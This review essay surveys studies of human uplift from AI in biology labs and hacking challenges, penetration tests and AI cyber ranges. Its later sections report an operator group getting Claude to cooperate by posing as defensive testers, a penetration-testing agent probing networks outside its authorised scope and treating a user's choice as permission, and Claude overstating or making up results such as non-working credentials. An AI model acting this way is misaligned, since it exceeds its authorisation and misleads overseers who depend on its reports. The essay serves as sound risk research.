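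Both readings are therefore partly right. Most people in both arms met a real barrier, and the trial was too small to show whether models helped a few more get past it. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that bad advice was part of the barrier, and this part could shrink as models improve.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, gives another reason it might understate the danger. Writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, he says the result depends on people's ability to use a model as well as on the model itself. Many participants may have been slow to learn, and it can take months for other companies to build tools that make a new model more useful. He still thinks the trial suggests the current risk was lower than most experts had believed.

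### Some people finished every step and had nothing to show for it

The Los Alamos pilot, which Romero-Severson and colleagues describe in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was much smaller. Ten Los Alamos employees with no bench experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a routine job that takes about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

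| Result | With the model (of 5) | Internet only (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished every step on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished every step within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Had the protein confirmed by a laboratory test | 3 | 2 |

One person in each arm passed every step but had no detectable protein at the end. The daily checks mainly showed whether the bacteria were growing, so these two people couldn't tell that they had failed. An attacker without a good test might be in the same position. A study that stopped at the last visible step would have counted both people as successes.

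Most of the first attempts that failed did so on the second day. All five people with the model and four of the five without it passed the first day. Of those, three people with the model and one without it passed the second day, and all four then passed the third. People with the model were thus more likely to go on from an intermediate step, which is the opposite of the cloning results. But with so few people, a difference of one or two could easily be luck, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

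The participants also had human help. When people said they were stuck, an expert offered assistance, such as help wording another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. The results therefore can't show how many would have finished with only a model. The models weren't always helpful. In early tests, people using a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Written answers from o1 seemed to solve this problem, but participants complained that their length slowed the work down.

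Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing future experiments into segments that everyone attempts, including those who failed the previous one. Researchers could then compare the two arms fairly at a late stage, which they can't do when only the people who reached that stage attempt it.

### What might change with newer models?

No comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The trial by Hong and colleagues took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new leading models while it ran. Righetti proposes repeating such trials about every six months. Now that there is a baseline, even a trial of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 15 percentage points.

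Forecasters who knew the 2025 results expected little change. Parry and colleagues report a median prediction that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues are less sure that progress will be so slow. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and that they handle badly written prompts better, which matters a great deal for novices.

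But newer models still make mistakes on harder cloning problems. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a set of tests in which models design cloning experiments, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Failed answers typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who knew the work could see the errors. When the model had ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of the 50 (72%) at least once. A user who could recognise the correct answer might therefore get a working protocol for all 36, while a user who took the first answer would get one for only about 27% of the tasks, so judgment could matter a great deal even for people who never improve a model's answer.

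Robots may reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents on biology tasks, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a standard DNA assembly. The first versions contained errors that stopped the program from running. The person only had to pass on the error messages, which made each fault obvious, and the model corrected the instructions. The assembly then worked in all three attempts.

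Automated laboratories still need skilled people. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan experiments from ordinary written requests and run the equipment. The person making a request needs less expertise than before, but other people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and Turner points out that they don't show that a novice could use such a system to do dangerous work.

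## Do human teammates solve hacking challenges that a model leaves unsolved?

Hacking competitions test more clearly than the biology studies whether people finish what a model starts. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, players look for a weakness that the organisers have built into a program, file or website, and solving the challenge reveals a secret string called the flag. The flag shows whether a player solved the challenge, so no grader has to judge how close an answer came. Trying a wrong idea usually takes minutes instead of days in the lab, and software can record every command and every message to a model. Researchers can also give the same challenges to a model alone and see which ones it fails.

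Hacking competitions leave out some of what makes a real intrusion difficult. The organisers pick the target and guarantee that there is a way in, whereas an attacker has to choose a target and may spend weeks on one with no usable weakness. Nobody is watching for intruders either, so a player can try many bad ideas without getting caught. People may therefore find it easier to finish a model's work in a competition than in a real attack.

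The flag also doesn't show who did the work. Someone using a model might fix an attempt where the model got stuck, supply an idea it lacked, or just submit a solution it had worked out. The last of these doesn't count as finishing the model's work, so the logs matter as much as the scores.

### No novice finished with Llama 3

In 2024, Meta ran an early trial of this kind, in which 62 of its employees attacked practice machines on Hack The Box, a training site (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge without a language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. Meta counted how many phases of the attack they completed: exploring the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges.

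| Group | Phases completed with Llama 3 | Average time per phase with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 minutes 12 seconds shorter |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 minute 44 seconds shorter |

Neither group's change in phases completed was statistically significant. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because everybody used the model second. Novices may have done better in the second hour because they had already practiced for an hour. But Wan and colleagues mention that some people had other meetings starting by then, and that some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers while observers watched. Randomizing the hour in which each person used the model would have addressed most of these problems.

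No novice completed every phase in either hour. If one in ten novices could have done so with Llama 3, the chance of seeing no completions among 31 people would be only about 4% (0.9 to the 31st power). So very few similar novices could finish such a challenge in an hour with that model, though some might have managed it in a day.

Meta also tested Llama 3 alone, in 85 runs against a different machine. It was good at finding network services and sometimes identified a weakness, but every attempt to exploit one failed. One participant in the human trial similarly said that the model evaluated possible next steps well but was poor at identifying specific exploits. A person working with Llama 3 would therefore often have had to supply the exploit, the part novices are least likely to know. The two tests used different targets, so they don't show whether the experts ever did this.

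### Most competitors gave the model the whole challenge

By late 2025 models could do much more of the work. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 24-hour competition on a university campus with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF. They could use a chat assistant with three of Anthropic's Claude models, the strongest being Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from the 38 people whose chats they collected. Nobody was assigned to work without a model, so the study describes how people used one but can't measure uplift.

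Before the competition, most participants expected to work with the model by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Most had also said that they preferred to understand a command before running it. But participants rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the model suggested, and they typically reported the result 23 seconds after the suggestion. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought that these participants were acting as an interface between the model and the computer, a job that a model with its own tools could have done.

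Running a command without studying it can be reasonable in a CTF, because it is often the quickest way to find out whether the command works, and a failed command does no harm. Against a real network, though, a failed command might alert the defenders.

Quick feedback didn't always rescue people. On hard challenges, those with little hacking knowledge often gave the model too little information at the start and then followed one wrong approach through many rounds. Some of the weakest teams kept asking for a complete solution to the same challenge in the same conversation, which Tang and colleagues compare to playing a slot machine. (They report a success rate of 13% for this habit, but their appendix defines that figure as a share of failures, so it's hard to say how well it worked.)

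Tang and colleagues also marked 30 "near misses" in the logs, in which the model gave a nearly correct flag or nearly correct instructions for finding it. They judged that the person noticed in five cases and failed to notice in four, and they couldn't tell in the other 21. Nine clear cases are too few to estimate how often people notice near misses, and a person who noticed one still had to finish the challenge.

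### Did skill with AI replace hacking skill?

The highest scorers generally reported knowing a lot about both hacking and AI. But among people who reported little hacking knowledge and a lot of skill with AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores and 91% solved several challenges. Of those who reported neither hacking knowledge nor skill with AI, 85% solved one challenge or none. Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI partly made up for missing hacking skill.

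Participants reported how many security challenges they had already solved with AI, and anyone with more than five counted as highly skilled with it. This is a problem because these people had already succeeded at similar tasks, and may have known more about hacking than their modest self-ratings suggest. The groups were also small. The percentages for the low-hacking, high-AI group are consistent with a group of just 11 people, and only three people had at least intermediate hacking skill but little skill with AI. Two of those three solved one challenge or none.

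The logs give some idea of how skill with AI could help. More skilled participants broke problems into steps and gave the model more context, and they succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a clear outcome, compared with 27% for less skilled participants. They also got far fewer refusals. One participant with no hacking background repeatedly asked the model to explain things, then used the answers to give it new tasks. This participant solved several challenges and came second among the complete beginners, but said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

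Experts' hacking knowledge helped in a different way, because they could tell the model what they suspected and what they had seen. One team observed that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which is the clearest case in the competition of people supplying a missing idea. On one of the hardest challenges, a team that shared such observations and suspicions solved the whole first part, getting further than any of the three autonomous agents whose logs the researchers examined. A team that added little made no progress, much like the agents. Solving the first part was an important milestone, but it isn't enough to earn a flag.

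Stronger teams also tended to give the model whole challenges early on, collect the easy points, and then break the remaining challenges into smaller pieces themselves. Weaker teams started with narrow questions and delegated more to the model as they got stuck. The stronger teams' order of work was better if human effort helps most where the model fails.

### Which challenges did people solve and agents fail?

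Tang and colleagues gave the same 17 challenges to four autonomous agents, each running on three Claude models. The best of these 12 combinations solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost roughly $95. Most human teams, many of which had access to the same models, did worse than this agent did alone.

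The results for each challenge show how much the agents left over. (The percentages imply that there were 43 human teams.)

| Who solved the challenge? | Number of challenges |
|---|---|
| At least one human team and at least one agent | 12 |
| Human teams only | 2 |
| Agents only | 0 |
| Nobody | 3 |

Only one team solved each of the two challenges that no agent solved, and it is unclear how much a model contributed. The teams also had more chances to get lucky, since there were 43 teams and 12 agents. So people added at most two challenges to what the best agent could solve.

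People and agents also struggled with different things. Agents did well when they could write a program and run it, and 11 of the 12 solved a logic challenge that fewer than half of the human teams solved. They had more trouble when a challenge needed a long series of interactions with unfamiliar tools. On the reverse-engineering challenges, which involve working out what a program does without its original code, the human teams succeeded slightly more often.

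### An agent solved two more challenges with human help

After the competition, the researchers asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and intervening. They solved two, which raised the score to 5,700, enough to have won the competition. Judging by the points, these were the only easy challenge of the five and one of the three medium ones. The hard challenge remained unsolved.

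Tang and colleagues describe one of the two in detail, the challenge that only one human team had solved during the competition. The agent needed to study a program that opened a window, but its computer had no display, and it used up its budget trying to make the program run. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to read the code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the program. The agent did the rest of the work.

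This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether people can finish from the point where a model stops. The person repaired a stalled attempt and supplied a missing idea, but the model completed the work after three short hints. For a defender, this is about as bad as a person finishing the work, and it may be worse, because giving the hints takes much less effort.

The experiment is also very small. Two successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%. The people helping had built the agent and presumably knew its habits, so their success is weak evidence of what a stranger could do. Some of their help worked around limits in the agent's set-up, such as the missing display and the firewall, and might have been unnecessary with a better one.

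The developers gave the agent both human help and another attempt, and the extra attempt alone might have been enough. The agent had already had up to three tries at each challenge. If a further try had a 10% chance of success on each of the five, the agent would solve at least two of them about 8% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain but could explain some of it. Running the agent again without help would have separated the effect of the help from that of the extra attempt.

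### One learner got past a broken tool

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one beginner through five challenges from Austria's national competition. The beginner, one of the paper's two authors, was a computer science student with about six years of IT work experience but none in hacking. An agent framework called CAI, running mostly on Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, planned the steps and used the tools.

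The learner solved four of the five. In one of these, the framework couldn't operate a debugging tool correctly, so the learner did a calculation by hand and then found the flag. This is one example of a novice repairing a stalled attempt. Solving this challenge took seven hours and 19 attempts, compared with an average of under two hours for earlier competitors who answered a survey. The learner and the framework spent ten hours and 20 attempts on the remaining challenge without solving it. Only one of the four survey respondents who had tried that challenge had succeeded.

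One learner's success shows that this is possible, but not how often it would happen. Other beginners may lack the learner's six years of IT experience, and few would keep going for ten hours. The learner never tried comparable challenges without CAI, and CAI never tried these without the learner, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the four flags. The survey respondents had also solved most of the challenges the learner solved, so the results show no obvious sign of uplift.

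### Did teams that mixed people and agents do better?

In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a larger competition, held in 2025 as part of a student event called CSAW. Teams chose how involved to be. In "human-in-the-loop" teams, people talked to a model and ran the tools. "Autonomous" teams built an agent and could not help it once it had started. "Hybrid" teams ran an agent but intervened when they wanted to. In the main contest, 22 teams solved at least one of the 16 challenges and submitted valid records.

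| Type of team | Teams | Average solved | Range | Different challenges solved by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | 17 | 2.7 | 1 to 8 | 13 |
| Autonomous | 2 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 | 8 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5 to 9 | 13 |

(The solve counts for individual challenges add up to an average of 3.2 for the human-in-the-loop teams, not 2.7. The order of the groups is the same either way.)

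Five challenges were solved by at least one hybrid team but by neither autonomous team. Three involved reverse engineering, an area where people did relatively well in the competition that Tang and colleagues studied. We would expect this pattern if people were helping agents that had got stuck.

It is weak evidence, however, because each team built its own agent, so the hybrid teams weren't helping the ones that had failed. A team that could build a good agent and work well with it was probably more skilled to begin with. For this reason, Xi and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to autonomy. There were also only two autonomous teams and three hybrid ones, so a single strong team could change the result. Human-in-the-loop teams solved all five of those challenges too, despite their low average, perhaps just because there were 17 of them.

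The human-in-the-loop teams' conversations closely resemble those from the campus competition. Xi and colleagues had a model label 48 of them, and it classed 29 as dependent on AI, meaning the model led the problem-solving and the person mainly asked for answers. These conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. The person shared the reasoning equally or led it in only eight of the 48. Two human reviewers checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12. Someone who gets a flag after two rounds has almost certainly passed on the model's solution.

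There were exceptions, including one team that selected and tested the model's ideas instead of supplying its own. It had the model read the code and list several possible routes to the flag, then chose the most practical route and checked each step with its own scripts.

The competition's rules kept some of the most relevant cases out of the results. Teams got credit for a flag only if their records showed how they had reached it with a model's help, so someone who gave up on the model and solved the rest alone might not appear. The organisers also excluded an autonomous run in which a person had told the agent what weaknesses to look for. That was a sensible way to keep the contest fair, but it removed an example of a person supplying a missing idea.

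### Novices understood programs faster with a model

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is the only human study described here that randomised when people had a model. It gave each of 24 novices and 24 experts two reverse-engineering challenges of similar difficulty, in random order, with a model available for one of them, chosen at random. This design avoids the main weakness of Meta's trial. The models were mostly from 2024, with GPT-4o as the default, and could summarise or rename parts of the program, look for weaknesses or answer questions.

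Participants wrote an explanation of how someone could get the flag, but did not have to capture it themselves. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, with one point for each of seven things to understand and an eighth for a fully correct solution. Across both challenges, with and without a model, novices averaged about 3 points and experts nearly 5, so the typical participant in either group gave a partial solution.

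With a model, novices' "understanding rate" rose by about 98%, to near the experts' rate. Experts gained little, and their difference was not statistically significant. But this rate is the score divided by minutes spent, so it could almost double without any more people solving a challenge. For example, a novice who earned 3 points in 43 minutes instead of 75 would have a rate of 0.07 instead of 0.04, which is roughly the change that Basque and colleagues observed. The number of people in each arm who earned the eighth point would be a better measure of completion.

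The benefits seem to have come early in the work. The models were good at recognising standard algorithms, which saves a novice from puzzling them out. People who did well usually asked about a piece of code when they first saw it, and asked about each piece only once or twice. Adding their own labels was associated with better understanding, but having the model add them was not. People chose how to work, so these comparisons don't prove that the habits caused the better scores, but they suggest that a model's summary helps most when the reader does something with it.

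Looking for weaknesses went less well. Three participants reported a nonexistent flaw in one program because the model had told them about it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on that code. One expert noticed that a reported flaw wasn't real. Ten explanations contained at least one mistake in both the group with a model and the group without, so the model seems to have changed some of the mistakes without adding to them.

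### What is left for a person to finish?

Basque and colleagues didn't test the models alone, but some of the same researchers later gave the two challenges to newer models. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) ran nine models five times on each challenge, with the same kind of tools that the people had used and nearly the same scoring. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 each matched the best human group on both challenges, in the sense that the tests ruled out a shortfall of more than one point out of seven. The other six models were less consistent.

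A person using one of those three models on these challenges would have little left to add. People may still have added something to GPT-4o in the earlier trial. The difference between people using one model and a newer model working alone reflects progress in AI more than what the people contributed.

People might be able to help the weaker models without much skill. Doria and colleagues found that the open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much better when they received the whole program as readable code at the start instead of having to search through it with tools. Part of these models' difficulty was therefore finding and handling the code, and someone who knew how to export it could remove that obstacle without understanding the program. Receiving the code at the start made no significant difference for the leading models.

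Large programs may still leave more for people to do. The successful models read a lot of code quickly and rarely went back, an approach that requires room for all the code. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that between 2% and 39%, depending on the type, were too big for a model that can hold a million tokens, even in the more compact of two formats. A person could help by choosing which parts to read, though nobody in these studies tested that, and a better agent might learn to choose for itself.

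## Can penetration testers carry an intrusion past the point where the model stops?

Unlike players in a hacking competition, penetration testers have no guarantee that a target has a weakness, so they have to decide which machines are worth attacking and when to give up on one. A person might be especially useful to an agent in making these decisions. In the experiment Yu and colleagues reported in November 2026, people with an agent got into the internal part of a practice network much more often than people without one. The agent alone did not get in, but the researchers ran it alone only once, and stronger models have completed other simulated intrusions with no human help.

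The researchers paired 40 testers, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair the agent. In each group of 20, 13 had sustained or extensive experience and only one was near beginner level, so we can learn little about novices from the study. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model that the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused authorised security work.

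Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network. They were given one entry address and a statement of what they could attack, and had to discover everything else. The network had an outer zone facing the internet and three internal zones behind a firewall: an office network, an operations network and a core network.

This set-up has no equivalent of a flag. That makes the task more like a real intrusion, but it also means the study has no criterion for full success and so can't measure completion. The closest milestone is whether a tester demonstrated a weakness on an internal machine. A real intruder would usually want more than that, such as particular data or control of the whole network.

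### The agent scored well without getting inside

| Result | People with the agent | People without it | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Demonstrated a weakness on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The agent alone outscored the average tester who had its help, and at least half of those testers scored well below the agent. Judged by score, people made the agent slightly worse, as novices often did in written biology tasks. But testers working with the agent got much further into the network than it did alone. The two measures give different results because an agent can score many points on a few outer machines. Eight of the 128 distinct findings in the study came only from the agent's single run.

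The agent raised the typical tester's score, but the highest score in the study, 158, went to someone without it. The best score with the agent was 135.

All 40 testers gained a foothold in the outer zone, so the groups that continued from there were still the randomly assigned ones. This avoids the usual selection bias in conditional rates, so the rates of 65% with the agent and 15% without it can be compared fairly. If the agent made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about three times in a thousand.

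Among testers who got inside, those with the agent demonstrated weaknesses on an average of 7.8 systems, and those without it on 8.0. The three who got in without the agent were probably among the strongest in their arm, while the 13 who got in with it presumably included some who would have failed on their own. If so, it is mildly surprising that the 13 did about as well as the three, and the agent may have kept helping them after they got in, but three people are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

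### What did people contribute?

Yu and colleagues used screen recordings and the agent's logs to identify 1,131 interventions by the 20 testers who had the agent. Two experts labelled the purpose of each intervention and recorded whether the agent then switched to a different line of attack or added a new one.

| Purpose of the intervention | Number | Share of all interventions | How often the agent changed its line of attack |
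|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (choosing a target, method or next step) | 544 | 48.1% | 45% |
| Constraining (limiting or stopping an action) | 243 | 21.5% | 46% |
| Giving information | 196 | 17.3% | 26% |
| Approving a proposal | 193 | 17.1% | 16% |
| Checking or asking for an explanation | 146 | 12.9% | 18% |
| Correcting an error | 40 | 3.5% | 20% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because an intervention could have several purposes.)

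Testers intervened 1,131 times but pointed out a mistake only 40 times. They seldom corrected the agent's work, at least explicitly, and mostly decided what it should do next. More than half of the interventions came when the agent was waiting for a reply, so part of a tester's job was to keep it running. The typical tester intervened 44 times, or about once every eleven minutes.

The logs also show how some of these decisions affected the intrusion. When the agent worked alone, it kept exploring one web application in the outer zone, where it found many weaknesses but no way further in. One tester's agent started on the same application and also got stuck. The tester sent it to a different application, and from there it got into the internal network. Of the 13 testers who got inside, 12 entered through that second application. The agent could evidently carry out this break-in, but when it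 worked alone it never focused on the right application.

Another tester's agent reported that it had exhausted the lines of attack it was trying. The tester told it to keep looking and search more widely, and it then gained another foothold and reached internal machines. A third tester got a similar report that the existing foothold offered no further opportunities. That tester accepted the report and stopped attacking, although most testers who had the agent managed to enter the same network.

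Typing "keep looking" takes no hacking skill, and a short program could send the same message whenever an agent stops. Yu and colleagues didn't test such a program. Experience may still matter for judging whether an agent has stopped too early, since a tester who always told it to continue could spend all eight hours on a dead end.

Other contributions needed more judgment. One tester had the agent use a machine it had already compromised to explore the internal network. Another stopped a slow attack and moved the agent to other targets. A third could tell from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the problem, changed its approach and eventually gained the highest level of access on an internal machine. The agent sometimes helped the tester too. In one run, it noticed that the tester had misread information about how the network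 was connected.

Human ideas didn't always work either. One tester suggested that the agent go in through a gateway, but it tried and failed, then turned to the web application that nearly everyone else had used. Two of the three testers who got inside without the agent went through the gateway, while no tester with the agent managed to. Since copies of the same agent tend to follow the same paths, testers who rely on it may all miss the same things. Testers without the agent made 16 findings that nobody in the other group made, and experts rated 11 of those as high or critical.

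### False findings and out-of-scope actions

Testers with the agent submitted 411 candidate findings, and the experts rejected 25.5% of them. Testers without it submitted 139, and the experts rejected about 19%, judging by these testers' average of 5.6 valid findings. The agent seems to have made each finding only a little less reliable, but testers with it submitted so many more that the experts rejected roughly 105 instead of 27.

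Some of the rejected claims were near-duplicates, such as using the same access to copy more data. Others were wrong, such as a report of an account takeover that nobody had demonstrated. A report could also describe a real finding inaccurately, as when one tester attributed stolen login details to the wrong machine.

An intruder who wrongly believes they have access will usually discover the mistake when they try to use it. One tester, for example, failed to reproduce a result and told the agent, which then corrected its code. The problem is worse for someone who inherits the agent's notes without having watched it work, because the evidence for a single finding was often spread over several files, and the 20 runs left 2,250 files in total.

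The agent also led people to attack things they had no permission to attack. Fifteen of the 20 testers with the agent took out-of-scope actions, 505 in total, compared with 2 of the 20 without it, who took 8. Four testers took 87% of the 505, but even without those four and their partners, more testers with the agent took out-of-scope actions than testers without it. The agent alone took 73 out-of-scope actions.

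In one run, the agent found a network outside the permitted area and began testing it without asking. In another, the tester chose one of the agent's proposals, and the agent treated the choice as permission. It continued even after recognising that the original authorisation didn't include the network.

A criminal has no authorised scope, so none of this would count against a real attack, although the extra probing could alert defenders. Yu and colleagues describe a firewall protecting the web applications but no security staff watching for intruders, so the experiment can't show how often defenders would have noticed the testers' methods.

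### One failed run is weak evidence

Yu and colleagues infer from the agent's run alone that deeper penetration "remains difficult without human involvement" in their setting, but a single failure is weak evidence for this. Suppose the agent alone would get inside 65% of the time, as often as the testers who had access to it. It would still fail 35% of the time. An agent that could never get inside would fail every time, which is only about three times as often (1 ÷ 0.35).

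More runs would help quickly. The table gives the chance that every run fails for three possible success rates. The last, 15%, is the rate for testers without the agent.

| Number of autonomous runs | If the true rate is 65% | If it is 40% | If it is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| 3 | 4% | 22% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 8% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 4% |

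If the agent failed three times in a row on its own, it would be hard to believe that it does as well alone as with a person. But its success rate alone could still be 40%, in which case people would be adding something useful but the agent would often succeed without them. It would take about 20 straight failures to conclude that the agent alone does worse than testers without it.

In practice, some of the autonomous runs would probably succeed, and the comparison would then need more runs. With 20 runs, five or fewer successes would be significantly below the 13 out of 20 that testers achieved with the agent (p = 0.025). An agent with a true success rate of 20% would score that low about 80% of the time. With ten runs, the result would be significant only if the agent succeeded at most once, which the same agent would do less than 40% of the time. Around 20 runs is therefore reasonable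 if the true gap is as large as 65% versus 20%.

These runs would have been cheap. Each tester received 1,000 yuan (about $150), and model fees came to about 5% of the testers' pay. If the fees for an autonomous run are about the same as for one tester, 20 runs would cost about as much as one more tester.

The logs give some reason to think the difference is more than luck, because they show an agent that got stuck where the lone agent did and then got in after a person redirected it. But they don't show how often an agent would have moved on by itself. The agent's results may also vary a great deal from run to run. One tester who intervened only 14 times scored 12, far below the 76 that the agent scored alone, while another intervened 27 times and scored 126. Testers who intervened more generally scored higher, but this could be because users have more to respond to when the agent is making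 progress.

The point where a model stops also depends on how much computation it can use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two simulated attacks. The models got further with more computation, and each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An agent that stalls after eight hours might therefore get past that point with more computation, and a person's help might add no more progress than an extra day of computing.

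### Can stronger models get inside without help?

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack when given a general goal. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16 steps on average.

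AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later results. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Someone who ran GPT-5.5 only once on that range would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and might have concluded that it needed a person to complete the attack.

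Cheaper models still stalled when AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the same company as the model in Yu and colleagues' experiment, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier. AISI couldn't tell from the records whether such models lack the hacking ability for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. This matters because a person who only says where to look next could make up for poor planning, but not for an attack that the model can't carry out.

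In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight networks with 156 internal machines and tested how well AI agents could spread from a first foothold. The best agent, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex tool, completed 31.7% of the tasks when it had only an entry address. With more concrete hints from people who already knew the answers, which could include the network's layout and known weaknesses, it still completed only 46.3%. A human partner would know less in advance but, unlike a fixed hint, could respond to the agent's actual difficulty. The agents' results also varied between repeats. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents on 1,148 simulated networks and likewise found a substantial gap between breaking into a first machine and carrying on through several parts of a network.

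By December 2026, the strongest models were completing a much harder range alone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, tested them and built their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen models do it on its earlier ranges.

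GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this range is unlikely to be below about 78%. That leaves little room for a person to make success more likely, though a person might still make it faster. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped the runs after eight hours, as Yu and colleagues did with theirs, at least half would have counted as failures.

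AISI lists many differences between Zero Energy and a real attack. The developers' safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and there were no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The Last Ones also begins after an attacker has gained access. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the agent gained footholds on the outside of the network but failed to get from there to the inside, and neither AISI range clearly tests that step. It would be odd if a model that can invent attacks on hardened systems stayed stuck on one web application for eight hours, but nobody has run GPT-6.2 Astra on Yu and colleagues' network.

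AISI also did not measure how much these models would help a human attacker, although Zorz notes that AISI expects a person steering the agent could improve the results. The human contribution that Yu and colleagues observed may already have disappeared for the best models, at least on networks with no active defenders. It probably remains for cheaper models. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, so open-weight models could stop needing a particular kind of human help fairly soon after the best closed models do. For now, people who want to avoid a company's safeguards may have to use a model that still needs some direction.

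### Attackers at a few decision points

Real attackers have worked with an agent in a similar way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in September 2025. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The group's operators chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be security staff doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tried stolen login details and sorted the data it took. People stepped in mainly to approve the move from exploring a target to attacking it, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of what to steal. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to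 four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Most testers in Yu and colleagues' study had a larger role than this. They steered the agent far more often than they approved its proposals, and many were still giving it directions once it was deep in the network.

A person who does 10% to 20% of the work might be indispensable or might add almost nothing. If the operators' approvals were only a formality, Claude could have carried out the same intrusions without them. But the approvals may also have filtered out mistakes. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its reports. The same problem led experts to reject a quarter of the findings in the controlled study. For the Claude intrusions, though, nobody counted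 the false reports the operators caught or measured what would have happened if they had missed them.

Claude kept detailed records of each intrusion, which made it easier for one operator to hand over to another. Anthropic also saw evidence that the group passed lasting access to additional teams after the first stage. This comes close to people taking over where a model left off, but Anthropic could observe only activity on its own service, and its report doesn't describe what those teams did next.

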